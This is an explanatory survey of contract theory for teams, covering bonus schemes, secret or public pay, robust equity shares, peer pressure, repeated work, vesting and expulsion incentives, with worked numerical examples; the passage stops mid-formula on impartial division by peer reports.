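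Halac and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why many American employers discourage or forbid staff from discussing pay. The secrecy hurts members as a group, because the employer's saving of 300 comes out of their bonuses. Employers also have other reasons for keeping pay secret, such as bargaining with staff one at a time, so these rules are only weak evidence that employers use secrecy to coordinate effort.

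If members do not know even their own terms, the employer can bring the expected total bonus close to 600. Suppose each member has a one percent chance of being promised 900 on success. Otherwise, the member gets 30,000 on success if the colleague was promised the 900, and nothing if not. This one percent chance of 30,000 is worth 300 on average, and the money comes only when the colleague is sure to work. The expected total is 612, but almost all members get nothing even though they work hard and succeed.

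*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) applies a related idea to people who gather information. Each believes there is a small chance that a colleague has the same assignment, and the prospect of a very large bonus in that case gives them a reason to work. The paper notes that the employer may not have the cash, assignments may leak, two people may be unable to do exactly the same task, and staff may dislike the risk.

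Uncertainty about the project itself can have a similar effect without secret pay. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) models two people who each decide whether to join a project that succeeds only if both do. Suppose joining costs each person 200 and success brings each 300. If they know all the payoffs exactly, a planner who wants both to join has to offer one of them a subsidy of 200, so that joining is safe even alone. If each instead has a slightly imprecise private estimate of how attractive joining is, a public subsidy of 50 each is enough. But the planner pays people for joining, so this works only where the planner can see who joins.

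### "Collaborate or monopolize"

Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, proposed a scheme with public and equal pay that costs barely more than 600. Its main device is an offer that one member publicly turns down. In the two-member version, it works like this:

1. Before any work starts, the first member publicly chooses "collaborate" or "monopolize". Collaborating gives each member a bonus of 303 on success. Monopolizing gives the first member 906 and the second nothing.
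2. After "monopolize", the second member has no reason to work. The first can work alone and expect 906/3 − 200 = 102.
3. Collaborating and then shirking would bring the first member at most 303/3 = 101, even if the second worked. Monopolizing is better, so a first member who plans to shirk would never collaborate.
4. The second member, on seeing "collaborate", concludes that the first is going to work. Working now brings the second 303 − 200 = 103 and shirking brings 101, so the second works.
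5. The first member foresees this and compares 103 from collaborating and working with 102 from monopolizing. The first collaborates, and both work.

The total is 606, but the employer can bring it as close to 600 as it likes. Yuan also proved that no scheme can guarantee joint work for 600 or less when members cannot observe one another's effort.

In a team of three, the first two members choose whether to collaborate or monopolize. If both collaborate, all three get just over 300. If either monopolizes, that person gets about 2,700 and the others get nothing. If both ask for the monopoly, a fixed ranking determines who gets it. The ranking can be arbitrary because it doesn't affect anyone's pay when both collaborate.

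The argument relies on repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Once step 3 rules out collaborating and then shirking, the second member's plan to shirk after "collaborate" is weakly dominated, because it does worse if the first member collaborates and makes no difference if the first member monopolizes.

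Unlike this standard, Winter's allows no other equilibrium, and Yuan's scheme has a bad one. Suppose the first member monopolizes, and both would have shirked after "collaborate". Switching to "collaborate" would then bring the first member only 34 instead of 102, so neither gains by changing. In this equilibrium, the project has a one-in-three chance of success. Yuan considers this outcome irrational, because a first member who collaborated would have given up 102 and could only make that worthwhile by working. But this argument holds only if the second member sees the choice the same way and not as a mistake.

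The margins in the example are also small, because Yuan chose them to bring the cost close to 600. A collaborating bonus of 360 and a monopoly bonus of 1,020 would give the first member 160 from collaborating and working, 140 from monopolizing, and at most 120 from collaborating and then shirking. Each step would depend on a difference of 20 instead of 1. The total cost would be 720, still less than the 900 for private offers.

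Yuan built on work by Cavounidis and Park (2025), in which the employer sets a total budget for bonuses and lets members divide it in turn. A member's choice of contract can show that they intend to work, much as turning down the monopoly does. According to Yuan, Cavounidis and Park's scheme sometimes costs less than Winter's, but it still costs more than the minimum and pays identical members unequally.

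Yuan points to Buffer as a possible application. Staff at the social media company choose between about 30 percent more equity and $10,000 more in salary. Buffer publishes everyone's choice, and about three quarters of the staff had taken the equity by February 2026. Taking equity could signal a plan to work hard, but it could also reflect optimism about the company or enough savings to do without the cash. And unlike Yuan's first member, a Buffer employee who takes the salary does not make colleagues lose their reward.

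Park and Sohn (2026), in *Pay to Quit*, use a public choice in another way. Each expert on a team checks one part of a finished product, and only that expert knows whether the part needs repair. If the employer rewards everyone who takes part in the repairs, experts with nothing to fix will join in as well. Park and Sohn would instead pay a higher success bonus to those who opt out. This keeps away both experts whose parts are sound and those who would have joined and shirked. Anyone who takes part must then be making a real repair, which reassures the others and lowers the bonuses they need.

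### How much each scheme asks of members

| Scheme | Total for 2 members | Total for 3 | Total for 10 | What members must work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance for everyone | 1,800 | 8,100 | 59 million | Only what their own work costs and adds |
| Unequal public bonuses | 1,200 | 3,900 | 8.9 million | That everyone with a larger bonus will work |
| Equal private bonuses | 900 | 1,869 | 20,000 | A long chain of inferences about offers they cannot see |
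| "Collaborate or monopolize" | 600 | 900 | 3,000 | What a colleague's refusal of the monopoly reveals |

Under dominance bonuses, members can choose to work without considering whether their colleagues will. The cheaper schemes depend on members trusting one another to reason correctly. In Winter's ten-member scheme, the person with the smallest bonus relies on the other nine. If one of the nine shirks by mistake, the person with the smallest bonus loses 100 on average by working.

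Private offers save money by lengthening the chain of reasoning that employees must follow. Drawing from a hundred numbers instead of three lowers the expected total from 1,000 to 903. But with a hundred, the person holding number 60 works because number 59 would, who works because number 58 would, and so on down to number 1. Employees probably would not follow sixty such steps. They might still work because they think a colleague is about as likely to work as not, but then the elaborate draw is not what persuades them.

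"Collaborate or monopolize" needs only a few steps for two members. The difficult step is inferring a colleague's future effort from an offer the colleague turned down.

Wu proved that a team whose members know each other's habits costs as much to motivate as a team of strangers if the chance of success depends only on how many people work. Teammates with a long history may correctly predict what the others will do, as in a Nash equilibrium, while strangers can only rule out choices that would make no sense for a colleague.

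When it matters which members work, a team whose members know each other can need less bonus money than a team of strangers. In another of Wu's examples, one of three members is a manager who achieves little alone but a lot with a subordinate. Bonuses just above 2 each, or just above 6 in total, make everyone working the only Nash equilibrium, while strangers would need a total of 7.

### When one worker may be enough

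The schemes so far deal with complementary efforts, but substitutable efforts reverse the problem. Suppose two engineers can each look for the same fault. Looking costs an engineer 200 and gives a 2/3 chance of finding it, and an engineer who does not look never finds it. The team succeeds with probability 2/3 if one engineer looks and 8/9 if both do, so the second adds only 2/9.

The bonuses from the first example are now reversed, so an engineer needs 300 to work if the colleague shirks and 900 if the colleague works. Getting both to work therefore requires 900 each, which also makes working the best choice whatever the colleague does. Halac and colleagues note that this holds for substitutable efforts in general. Pay that makes joint work an equilibrium already makes working dominant, so uncertainty about other people's bonuses saves no money.

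But the employer may not want both engineers to look. Paying one engineer 300 on success costs 200 on average. Paying both 900 each costs 1,600 on average, an extra 1,400 for two more successes in every nine attempts. Unless success is worth more than 6,300 to the employer, it is better to give the job and the bonus to one engineer. If the employer offered each engineer 600, one would look and the other would free-ride, but each would prefer to be the free-rider.

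Unequal pay can also make sense when the employer wants everyone to contribute. *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) studies identical researchers who are working towards a single breakthrough and are tempted to wait for a colleague to find it. While a researcher is doing little and can leave a lot to the others, the employer must pay more for each further bit of effort. Extra effort becomes cheaper once the researcher is doing most of the work and has little left to leave to others. The employer may therefore do best with one highly paid leader who works very hard and a group of followers on equal, lower pay. Yildirim found this more likely in small teams, with patient researchers, and when the employer badly wants a quick result. In Winter's scheme, by contrast, unequal pay overcomes members' doubts about one another, and everyone does the same amount of work.

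### Naming one person responsible

There is another reason to single out one member, even when the project needs several. The bonus schemes above all assume that the employer will withhold everyone's bonus after a failure. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) considers an employer who dislikes punishing people for failures they did not cause.

In the model, at least two people must contribute. Any member can take charge and ask the others for help, and members act in turn and can see what their colleagues have done, so failed coordination is not the problem. After the project, the employer decides whom to back with bonuses, promotions or better assignments.

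If one member declines to take charge, the project can still succeed because somebody else may step forward. Only the last person who had the chance is responsible for the failure, and the employer does not know who that was. In a team of two, the chance that either member is to blame is at most one half. Suppose the employer finds withholding a bonus of 300 from an innocent person as bad as losing 700. Withholding it from either member saves 300 but brings an expected loss of at least 350. The employer therefore pays both, and because members foresee this, nobody takes charge.

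Li and Schnedler solve this by naming one person responsible in advance and guaranteeing that the others will keep the employer's backing whatever happens. The named person can no longer leave the job to someone else, so they take charge. Without the guarantee, the employer could still punish anyone, so the named person could again hope that a colleague would step forward, and the employer would again be unsure whom to blame. Only the named person takes the blame for a failure, though every member whose contribution was necessary earns some of the credit for a success.

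This argument applies to rewards that an employer can grant or withhold at will. If a contract ties the bonus to a result that a court can verify, the employer owes nothing after a failure and doesn't have to judge anyone. The solution also requires colleagues who help when asked. In the model, they help because refusing someone who is contributing is unpleasant. If they felt no such pressure, the named person would have no reason to try, since that person cannot succeed alone.

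## Theory: why plain equity shares are common, and how to divide them

To set the right success bonus, an employer has to know what each member's work costs and how much it adds to the chance of success. Setting fixed shares of the output requires less knowledge. That may explain why so many teams use them, even though Holmstrom's theorem shows that no such division leads to efficient effort.

### Pay that survives surprises

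Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a contract designer who knows only some of the things team members can do, while the members know all their options. For example, an airline that writes one contract for all its cabin crews cannot foresee every situation they will meet. The designer judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the worst result it could lead to, whatever else the members can do. Dai and Toikka assume that members never pay fines and that, if their game has several equilibria, they play the one the designer likes best.

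In an early draft, Dai and Toikka (2017) illustrate the danger with a contest. Two workers compete for a bonus of, say, 100. The one who produces more wins it, and they split it if they tie. Suppose each can also sabotage the other's work, or take credit for it, without effort. A worker who does this gets the full 100 if the other works honestly and 50 if the other does the same, whereas an honest worker facing such a colleague gets nothing. Both therefore do it, and neither produces anything. The employer pays 100 for no output and would have done better to offer no bonus.

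The contest fails because the workers disagree about which results are good, but much milder disagreement is enough to make a contract fail. For almost any contract under which members rank results differently, Dai and Toikka construct extra options that let one member gain by moving the team to a different result, then let a colleague gain by moving it again, until the team ends close to the worst result possible. Such a contract guarantees the employer no more profit than paying nothing. To avoid this, everyone's pay has to rise and fall together in fixed proportions. To maximize guaranteed profit, an employer should therefore pay for the joint result even when individual performance is measurable.

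If the members also divide the whole output, each must receive a fixed share of it. Suppose two members receive 60 and 40 when output is worth 100. If output is worth 50 instead, their pay must keep the same proportions and add up to 50, so they receive 30 and 20.

A success bonus for the whole team also makes members' pay rise and fall together, but members can still gain at the expense of whoever keeps the rest of the revenue. Suppose the six members of the worked example can either produce 449 units for certain or gamble on a method that yields 450 units one time in ten and otherwise nothing. With a bonus of 112.5 each for reaching 450 units, each member earns 11.25 on average from the gamble and nothing from the safe method. They therefore gamble, and average output falls from 449 units to 45. With fixed shares, they would choose the safe method. Dai and Toikka proved that fixed shares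 also give an outside owner the best profit guarantee.

Free-riding limits what shares can guarantee. Take a known plan that produces output worth *v*, in which member *i* bears a cost *c*ᵢ and holds a share *α*ᵢ. Suppose this member discovers an option that costs nothing but produces less. The member will switch if the saving in effort exceeds their share of the lost output, so output can fall by as much as *c*ᵢ/*α*ᵢ. If everyone finds such an option, what remains is

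*v* − (*c*₁/*α*₁ + *c*₂/*α*₂ + … + *c*ₙ/*α*ₙ).

This is largest when shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs, which gives a guarantee of

*v* − (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If a plan costs one member 100 and another 400, the best shares are one third and two thirds, and the guarantee is positive when output is worth more than 900. With equal shares, or shares in proportion to cost, output would have to be worth more than 1,000. When *n* members bear equal costs, output has to exceed *n* times their total cost.

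In the six-member team, everyone working at 75 fails this test because the output of 675 is only twice the total cost. Everyone working at 12.5 passes, with an output of 112.5 and a total cost of 9.4. This guarantees the team a surplus of 56.25, which is a little over half of the 103 that equal sharing delivers when members have no hidden options, and a sixth of the efficient surplus of 337.5.

The criterion is extremely cautious because it gives full weight to options that nobody has reason to expect. Dai and Toikka note that a designer who knew all of the members' options would generally choose different shares.

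### Members who do not know the odds

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) instead assumes that the members are uncertain. They know the average output that each combination of efforts produces, but not how widely output varies around it. Members with fixed shares can ignore this variation, because their average pay depends only on average output. But it changes the average value of a bonus for reaching a target. If output averages 300 units, a bonus of 112.5 for reaching 450 is worth nothing when output is always exactly 300, but an average of 75 when output is 450 two times in three and zero otherwise.

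Zuo looks for efforts that would be a Nash equilibrium under every pattern of luck consistent with the known averages. If any member's pay isn't linear, the only such equilibrium is zero effort by everyone, because at any higher level of effort, a member could work slightly less for the same average pay under some pattern of luck.

Zuo describes these members as averse to uncertainty, but the requirement is much stronger than caution. If pay rises faster and faster with output, luck can only increase a member's average pay, so the worst case is no luck. A member who planned for that worst case would still gain by working.

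The theorem also assumes that output is zero if any one member idles, which is not true of the six-member team. Under that assumption, everyone idling is an equilibrium with fixed shares too. Zuo's result is therefore weak evidence that people with a target bonus would stop working. It shows that no positive level of effort is guaranteed under every possible pattern of luck.

### A case for nonlinear joint bonuses

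The argument for straight-line pay weakens when members cannot affect one another's results. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, considers workers with separate tasks whose individual successes the employer can see. Suppose there are two workers and each success is worth 100. Working costs a worker 25 and always succeeds, but each worker may have an easier option unknown to the employer.

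If the employer pays 50 for each worker's own success, a worker will switch to a free option that succeeds more than half the time. In the worst case, that option succeeds just over half the time, and the employer earns about 25 per worker.

Now suppose the employer pays each worker 50 only if both succeed. A colleague who works always succeeds, so the temptation to switch is the same as before. But if both switch, they both succeed only a quarter of the time. The employer then pays each worker 12.5 on average instead of 25, and earns 37.5.

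This bonus fails if the workers have many options of intermediate difficulty. When one worker eases off a little, the other's chance of a bonus falls, which gives the other a reason to ease off further. In this example, enough of these steps can bring the chance of success close to zero. Combining separate pay with a joint bonus works better. Paying 30 for a worker's own success and another 20 if both succeed guarantees about 26.7 per worker, slightly more than separate pay. Kambhampati proved that some mixture of this kind always beats the best separate pay. Paying each worker a share of the pair's total output does not beat separate pay, because the part that depends on the colleague's output costs money without changing anyone's effort.

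The proof requires the employer to know that the workers are identical and independent, and to see who succeeded, so the work it describes is not team production. Dai and Toikka's worst cases, by contrast, depend on the assumption that members can damage one another's results.

### Dividing shares among unequal members

The square-root rule suits a designer who fears surprises. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, instead assume that the designer knows how efforts combine, and work out who should get the next bit of pay. Three quantities matter for each member:

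- **Productivity** is how much the team's performance rises with a little more effort from this member, if everyone else's effort stays the same.
- **Centrality** is how much performance rises in total when this member has a stronger incentive to work, including the way colleagues respond.
- **Responsiveness** is how much extra effort a little more pay buys. It is high for people who value extra money highly and whose effort doesn't quickly become more costly.

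Under the best contract, the product of the three factors is equal for everyone who receives incentive pay. If it were higher for one member than for another, moving a little pay from the second to the first would raise performance at no extra cost.

The six-member team produces 75 units in total however it divides the shares, because no member's effort changes what a colleague's effort adds. But equal shares keep the total cost of effort lowest.

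The division matters when one member mainly makes others productive. Suppose member 1 produces nothing alone but helps members 2 and 3, and output is

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + *g* *a*₁(*a*₂ + *a*₃),

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are their efforts and *g* is the strength of the help. An effort of *a* costs *a*²/2, and the three divide the whole output in shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Each works until the cost of a little more effort equals their share of what it adds:

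*a*₁ = *s*₁ *g* (*a*₂ + *a*₃)

*a*₂ = *s*₂(1 + *g* *a*₁)

*a*₃ = *s*₃(1 + *g* *a*₁)

Let *g* be √1.5, or about 1.22. If member 1 gets no share, they do nothing and output is 1. Output is highest, at 1.5, when member 1 gets a one-third share.

At that point, a unit of effort from member 1 adds 1.22 to output, less than the 1.5 that a unit from member 2 or 3 adds. But raising member 1's effort by one unit also leads the other two to add 0.82 units between them, which adds another 1.22 to output. Member 1 responds with a further third of a unit, and the cycle repeats at a third of its previous size each time. The total gain in output is 3.67, which is member 1's centrality. The same calculation gives 3 for each of the others. All three are equally responsive to pay, and marginal output times centrality is the same for each: 1.22 × 3.67 = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

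The way members 2 and 3 split the remaining two thirds does not affect output, but an equal split costs them the least effort. Member 1's best share depends heavily on *g*:

| Strength of help (*g*) | Best share for member 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.14 |
| 1.22 | 33% | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 2.84 |

Helpers whose work has little effect should get no share, because any share they hold reduces the incentives of the people who produce.

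### When pay should be concentrated and when nearly equal

Dasaratha and colleagues consider a team of four risk-averse members. Two are twice as productive alone, and the other two are twice as good at complementing their colleagues. When efforts barely affect one another, the best contract pays the independent producers about sixteen times as much as the collaborators. As complementarity grows, the two pairs' pay becomes equal, and then the collaborators earn much more. An employer who ignores strong spillovers can lose most of the possible profit.

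Pay also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's. Suppose one member's effort counts twice as heavily in production as a colleague's, and neither minds risk. With an elasticity of 5, the best contract pays that member 32 times as much as the colleague. With an elasticity of 1 it pays twice as much, and with an elasticity of one half about 1.4 times. In a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest truck, efforts cannot replace one another, and equal pay is best. If efforts are perfect substitutes, only the most productive members should get incentive pay.

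It can also be best to leave some contributors without equity. *Equity pay in networked teams* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2023) found that the holders should form a tight-knit group, in which any two either complement each other directly or both complement a third holder. Spreading equity across loosely connected groups dilutes each group's incentives, with little spillover between groups to make up for it.

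Under the best division of shares, holders who would be equally productive alone all have the same total of colleagues' shares, with each colleague's share weighted by the strength of their tie to the holder.

Suppose the tie between members 1 and 2 has strength 1, and the tie between 1 and 3 has strength 0.8. If the tie between 2 and 3 is no stronger than 0.2, members 1 and 2 should each hold half the equity and member 3 none. If that tie strengthens to 0.5, the best shares are 43, 37 and 20 percent for members 1, 2 and 3. Member 2 gets a smaller share because of working better with member 3, so members may avoid building working relationships that would help the team.

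A designer has to estimate all these ties. Dasaratha and colleagues found that modest errors in the estimates do little harm when spillovers are moderate. But when spillovers are strong and the team almost splits into separate groups, even a tiny error can direct pay to the wrong group.

### Choosing the team

The number of possible teams doubles with each added candidate, so thirty candidates allow more than a billion teams. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys research on whether a computer can find a good team without checking every one. Most of this research relies on the same work-or-shirk model used for success bonuses. Each member of the chosen team gets a share of the reward just large enough to make working worthwhile when the others work. The employer keeps the rest and wants the team that leaves the largest profit.

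The most productive team can be a bad choice, as with the two engineers looking for the same fault. In one of Feldman's examples, a second worker raises the chance of success from one half to three quarters, but getting both to work would require paying them twice the reward in total.

How close a fast algorithm can get to the best team depends on how the members' work combines:

| Effect of other members' work on each member's contribution | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
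|---|---|
| None: contributions add up | A profit as close to the best as the employer likes |
| Others' work makes it smaller | Some fixed fraction of the best profit, but not arbitrarily close to it |
| Others' work makes it larger | No fixed fraction |

The negative results hold unless certain famously hard computing problems turn out to be easy or the algorithm can check an enormous number of teams. When each person's contribution shrinks as others work, the method gives each candidate a price that rises with the square root of their cost of effort. It picks the team whose chance of success exceeds its total price by the most, then removes members until pay is at most half the reward. The fixed fraction can be small, since one step of the proof guarantees only 1/128.

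Complementary efforts are the hardest case, although they are often the reason for forming a team. Zuo also found that when efforts are complementary, no fast algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best division of shares. These limits matter to a platform choosing among thousands of workers. A start-up with ten candidates has only 1,024 possible teams to compare, and its main difficulty is estimating each team's chance of success.

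### The cost of fair or equal shares

The most profitable shares can look unfair. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with two members, scaled up here so that success is worth 1,000. Working costs each member 50. The first member's work adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success, and the second's adds 25. The smallest shares that get them to work are 10 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second, so the member who contributes more gets less.

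Chen and colleagues call a contract fair if no member would gain by swapping shares with another, after accounting for how everyone's effort would change. The contract above is unfair because the first member would net 50 on average after a swap instead of 25, even though the second would stop working. Raising the first member's share to 13.3 percent makes the contract fair, because the first member then nets 50 without swapping and the second would lose by swapping.

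| Contract | First member's share | Second member's share | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 10% | 20% | 525 |
| Fair | 13.3% | 20% | 500 |
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 450 |

When each member's contribution shrinks or stays the same as others work, the best fair contract always sets a minimum share and pays more only to those who need more in order to work. An employer earns at most about 1.445 times as much with the best fair contract as with the best equal one. These calculations leave out any effect of resentment on effort, so they may overstate how much fairness reduces the employer's earnings.

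Without a fairness requirement, the gap between the most profitable contract and an equal one can be larger. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* that the worst-case gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With two candidates, unequal shares can earn the employer up to 1.71 times as much as equal ones.

Allowing some inequality removes most of this cost. If the highest share among *n* candidates may be √*n* times the lowest, the employer can secure at least a third of the best possible profit. Ding and colleagues compare such limits on inequality to the pay ratios in Spain's Mondragon cooperatives, where the highest wage is between three and nine times the lowest. A ratio of nine would be enough for that guarantee with 81 candidates.

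## Theory: repeated work, peer reports and the threat of removal

Most of the schemes described so far rely on the joint result, because that is all the employer can see. Team members who work side by side can usually also see who is coasting. They can press that colleague to do better, reduce their own effort in return, tell the employer or vote to remove the person. Any of these responses can curb free-riding, but members may also have reasons to use them against colleagues who have done nothing wrong.

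### Peer pressure

In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) subtracted from each member's payoff a cost of peer pressure that falls as the member works harder. The cost may be shame, which a member feels only if colleagues can see the shirking, or guilt, which a member feels even if nobody sees it. In the six-member team, an extra unit of effort earns a member 0.25 under equal sharing, so each stops at 12.5. If every unit short of 75 also brings discomfort worth 1.25, an extra unit is worth 1.5 to the member, and everyone works at 75.

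More pressure can leave the team worse off. If members feel the same discomfort for every unit short of 100, they still stop at 75, because further effort would be more unpleasant than the discomfort it avoids. Each member now suffers 31.25 of discomfort for missing the norm, and so ends up with 25 instead of 56.25.

Someone also has to apply the pressure. Suppose one member has dropped to 12.5 while the others work at 75, and a reprimand would bring that member back to 75. Output would rise by 62.5 units, worth 93.75, and each member would receive 15.63 of it. If each colleague would give up 20 to avoid giving the reprimand, nobody gives it, although the five colleagues would gain 78 between them. Members can therefore free-ride on punishment as well as on work. Joint pay gives them more reason to speak up than a fixed wage, under which they would gain nothing, but that reason weakens as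 more people share the output. Kandel and Lazear used peer pressure to explain why partnerships are common among people in similar occupations, who can readily judge one another's work.

A team could punish members who let shirking pass, but then it would also need to punish those who failed to punish them. Levine and Modica (2016) concluded that members must guard one another, and that this requires a relationship with no definite end.

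### Working together repeatedly

When the same people work together month after month, a member can punish a shirker by shirking in return. Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, found that this threat can make a modest joint bonus the best form of pay.

In the two-member team from the earlier examples, work costs each member 200, and each shirker multiplies the chance of success by 1/3. If the project runs for only one month, each member needs a bonus of 300 to work when the other does. Now suppose the project repeats every month, members see each other's effort, and they value a payoff next month at 90 percent of the same payoff this month. Both work until somebody shirks, and after that neither works again.

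With a bonus of 231, a member who works gets 31 a month. Shirking once raises that month's payoff to 77, a gain of 46, but the member then gets 26 instead of 31 in every later month, and those losses are worth 48 today. Both members therefore keep working for a bonus of 231 each, which is less than they would need if they worked together only once.

Joint pay can be cheaper even if the employer can see who completed which task. If each member's bonus depended only on their own task, a colleague's shirking would not affect their pay, and they could not reduce the colleague's pay in return. Each would again need 300. Arya, Fellingham and Glover made this argument in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* for managers whose individual results are measurable. A group measure gives each manager a reason to monitor the others and a way to punish them.

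The threat works only because it is an equilibrium for both members to shirk. Under Winter's scheme, the employer pays extra to eliminate that equilibrium, but here the employer saves money by leaving it in place. At the dominance bonus of 900, neither member could credibly threaten to stop working.

Repetition can also sustain effort when members know when the relationship will end. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, describes a version with two periods. In the two-member team, the last month needs the full bonus of 300. At that bonus, members may settle on both working, which gives each 100, or both shirking, which gives each 33. The first month's bonus can then be 225, because a member who shirks that month gains 50 but loses 67 the next month if the colleague responds by shirking.

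These arrangements can fail because carrying out the threat hurts both members. After one lapse they may prefer to forgive each other, and a member who expects forgiveness is less deterred from shirking. The team also may not start out in the good equilibrium.

Team members may also cooperate against the employer by taking turns to work. For example, each of the two engineers looking for the same fault has a two-in-three chance of finding it if they look, and looking costs them 200. With a bonus of 400 each, they average 156 each after costs if both always look, and 167 if they take turns. Glover notes that this temptation arises when one member's effort can substitute for another's and pay is not high enough to overcome it. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 450 for both to do better by always looking.

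The importance of who observes whom also depends on whether efforts are complementary. In Li and Xiong's *Incentives in Networked Teams*, members first prepare, then see what some of their colleagues did and decide whether to continue. When efforts are substitutable, incentives depend only on how many members are active, not on who observes whom.

### When the threat of removal works

Removal can punish a shirker without the rest of the team having to stop work. Let *g* be what a member gains from shirking for a month, after subtracting any pay lost through lower output. Let *q* be the chance that colleagues notice and remove the member, and let *V* be the value today of staying in the team instead of taking the next best alternative. The threat deters shirking if

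*g* ≤ *q* × *V*.

A member of the six-person team gains 39.06 by cutting effort from 75 to 12.5. If the team works every month, members discount the future as before and an expelled member earns nothing elsewhere, the value of staying, *V*, is 9 × 56.25 = 506. A removal chance of about 8 percent is then enough to deter the member from cutting effort. If an equally good team would take the member next month, *V* is close to zero and even certain removal would not be enough.

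Colleagues sometimes remove the wrong person. If a hard-working member faces a chance *f* of removal, working hard reduces the chance of removal by only *q* − *f*, so the condition becomes *g* ≤ (*q* − *f*) × *V*.

Equity makes *V* change over time. Suppose each of five founders will receive 2 million after 60 months if their company succeeds, and the chance of success is 20 percent. Each claim is worth 400,000 on average at payout, and founders discount it by 1 percent a month. Their salaries match what they could earn elsewhere for the same work, so a founder who is removed loses only the unvested part of the claim. Shirking for a month gains a founder 10,000 and leads to removal 5 percent of the time. The table gives the expected loss from removal under three vesting rules. A founder gains by shirking when that loss is below 10,000.

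| Months completed | Nothing vests until payout | Everything vests at month 48 | Equal monthly vesting over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,943 | 10,943 | 10,943 |
| 24 | 13,928 | 13,928 | 6,964 |
| 47 | 17,550 | 17,550 | 366 |
| 49 | 17,907 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 19,800 | 0 | 0 |
| After payout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A claim that vests all at once deters shirking more strongly as the vesting date approaches, because the money is closer, but stops deterring it once the claim vests. Monthly vesting avoids this sudden drop, but in this example it stops deterring shirking after only eight months. Regular profit shares also deter shirking less as a known end date approaches, because there is less future income left to lose.

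The threat also weakens when the company is in trouble. If the chance of success falls from 20 to 10 percent, every figure in the table halves. Founders who could lose everything at month 24 would then face an expected loss of 6,964 for shirking, too little to deter them.

### Expelling a member for gain

Forfeited equity has to go somewhere. If it goes to the remaining members, they have a reason to remove people who worked hard.

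Suppose the five founders have finished the work and are about to divide 10 million. Each is due 2 million. If four of them expel the fifth, they get 2.5 million each, a gain of 0.5 million however hard the fifth worked.

In general, let *n* members share a pot of *S* equally, and let *L* be what the pot loses if the majority expels *k* of them. *L* includes work that the expelled members would still have done, as well as legal costs and damages. Expulsion pays those who remain if

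(*S* − *L*)/(*n* − *k*) > *S*/*n*, which means *L* < *kS*/*n*.

The majority gains by expelling members whenever those members' claims are worth more than the pot loses from their expulsion. If five founders share a pot of 10 million equally, expelling one benefits the other four only if the pot shrinks by less than 2 million. Early on, losing a founder might cut the pot to 7 million, leaving the other four with 1.75 million each instead of 2 million, so they have good reason to keep the fifth. The danger of expulsion for profit grows as the work nears completion, because losing a founder then reduces the pot by less. If nothing vests until payout, the threat of removal also deters shirking most at that stage.

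Three founders could go further and expel two, for 3.33 million each. But two of those three would then have a majority and could expel the third. A founder who expects to be the third will vote against the first expulsion. The same worry may protect a group of four, since expelling one of them would leave three, but it does not protect the fifth founder.

The prospect of being expelled for others' gain also weakens the incentive to work. Suppose a hard-working founder has a 20 percent chance of being the one expelled at the end, and a shirker has a 25 percent chance. Hard work then lowers the chance of losing the claim by only 5 percentage points, and founders may gain more by spending their time making allies.

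Several safeguards are possible, but most of them also make it harder to remove a real shirker:

- **Vested claims.** If 80 percent of the fifth founder's claim has vested, the other four gain only 0.1 million each from expulsion. The penalty for shirking shrinks by the same 80 percent.
- **No removals after the work is done.** This rule costs nothing in effort, because there is no more effort to encourage. But the majority can act a month earlier. If the fifth founder's last month of work adds 100,000 to the pot, the others still gain 0.475 million each.
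- **Forfeits that leave the team.** If an outside claimant receives the fifth founder's share, the other four gain nothing and the penalty for shirking stays the same. They then have less reason to go through the unpleasant business of removing a real shirker, while the claimant profits from removals and may encourage them.
- **A requirement to show cause.** This helps if there are records, such as missed deadlines. In team production there may be only the word of colleagues, each of whom stands to gain 0.5 million. Demanding stronger proof protects honest members but lets more shirkers escape. In the vesting example, if the chance of removal fell from 5 to 2 percent, even the largest expected loss would be 7,920, too little to deter shirking.

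An outside arbiter can make expelling members for gain unprofitable if it rarely upholds wrongful removals. Suppose a case costs the four founders 300,000. If the arbiter upholds one wrongful removal in ten, they expect to win 200,000, which is less than the case costs. If it upholds three in ten, they expect to win 600,000, and the attempt is profitable. Making the losing side pay damages would help, as long as the arbiter can usually tell a shirker from a member who was wrongly removed. An arbiter who arrives after the work is done may have little evidence beyond members' reports about one another.

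### Dividing a sum by peer reports

Members' reports are most useful when members have no reason to lie, but the obvious way to use ratings gives them a reason. Suppose four members score one another from 1 to 10 and divide a pot in proportion to the points they receive. If everyone gives everyone 8, each member has 24 points and receives 25 percent of the pot. If one member instead gives the other three 1 each, their totals fall to 17 and that member's share rises to 32 percent. If all four do this, each receives 25 percent again and the scores contain no information.

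The remedy is to make each person's share independent of their own report, so that someone who cares only about their own share cannot gain by lying. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) studied rules of this kind in *Impartial division of a dollar*. Each member reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another, for example that Ana deserves twice as much as Ben. De Clippel and colleagues also required that if a division agrees with every report, the rule must choose it.

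With three members, they proved that only one rule meets these requirements. It gives the first member

1/(1 + *a* + *b*),

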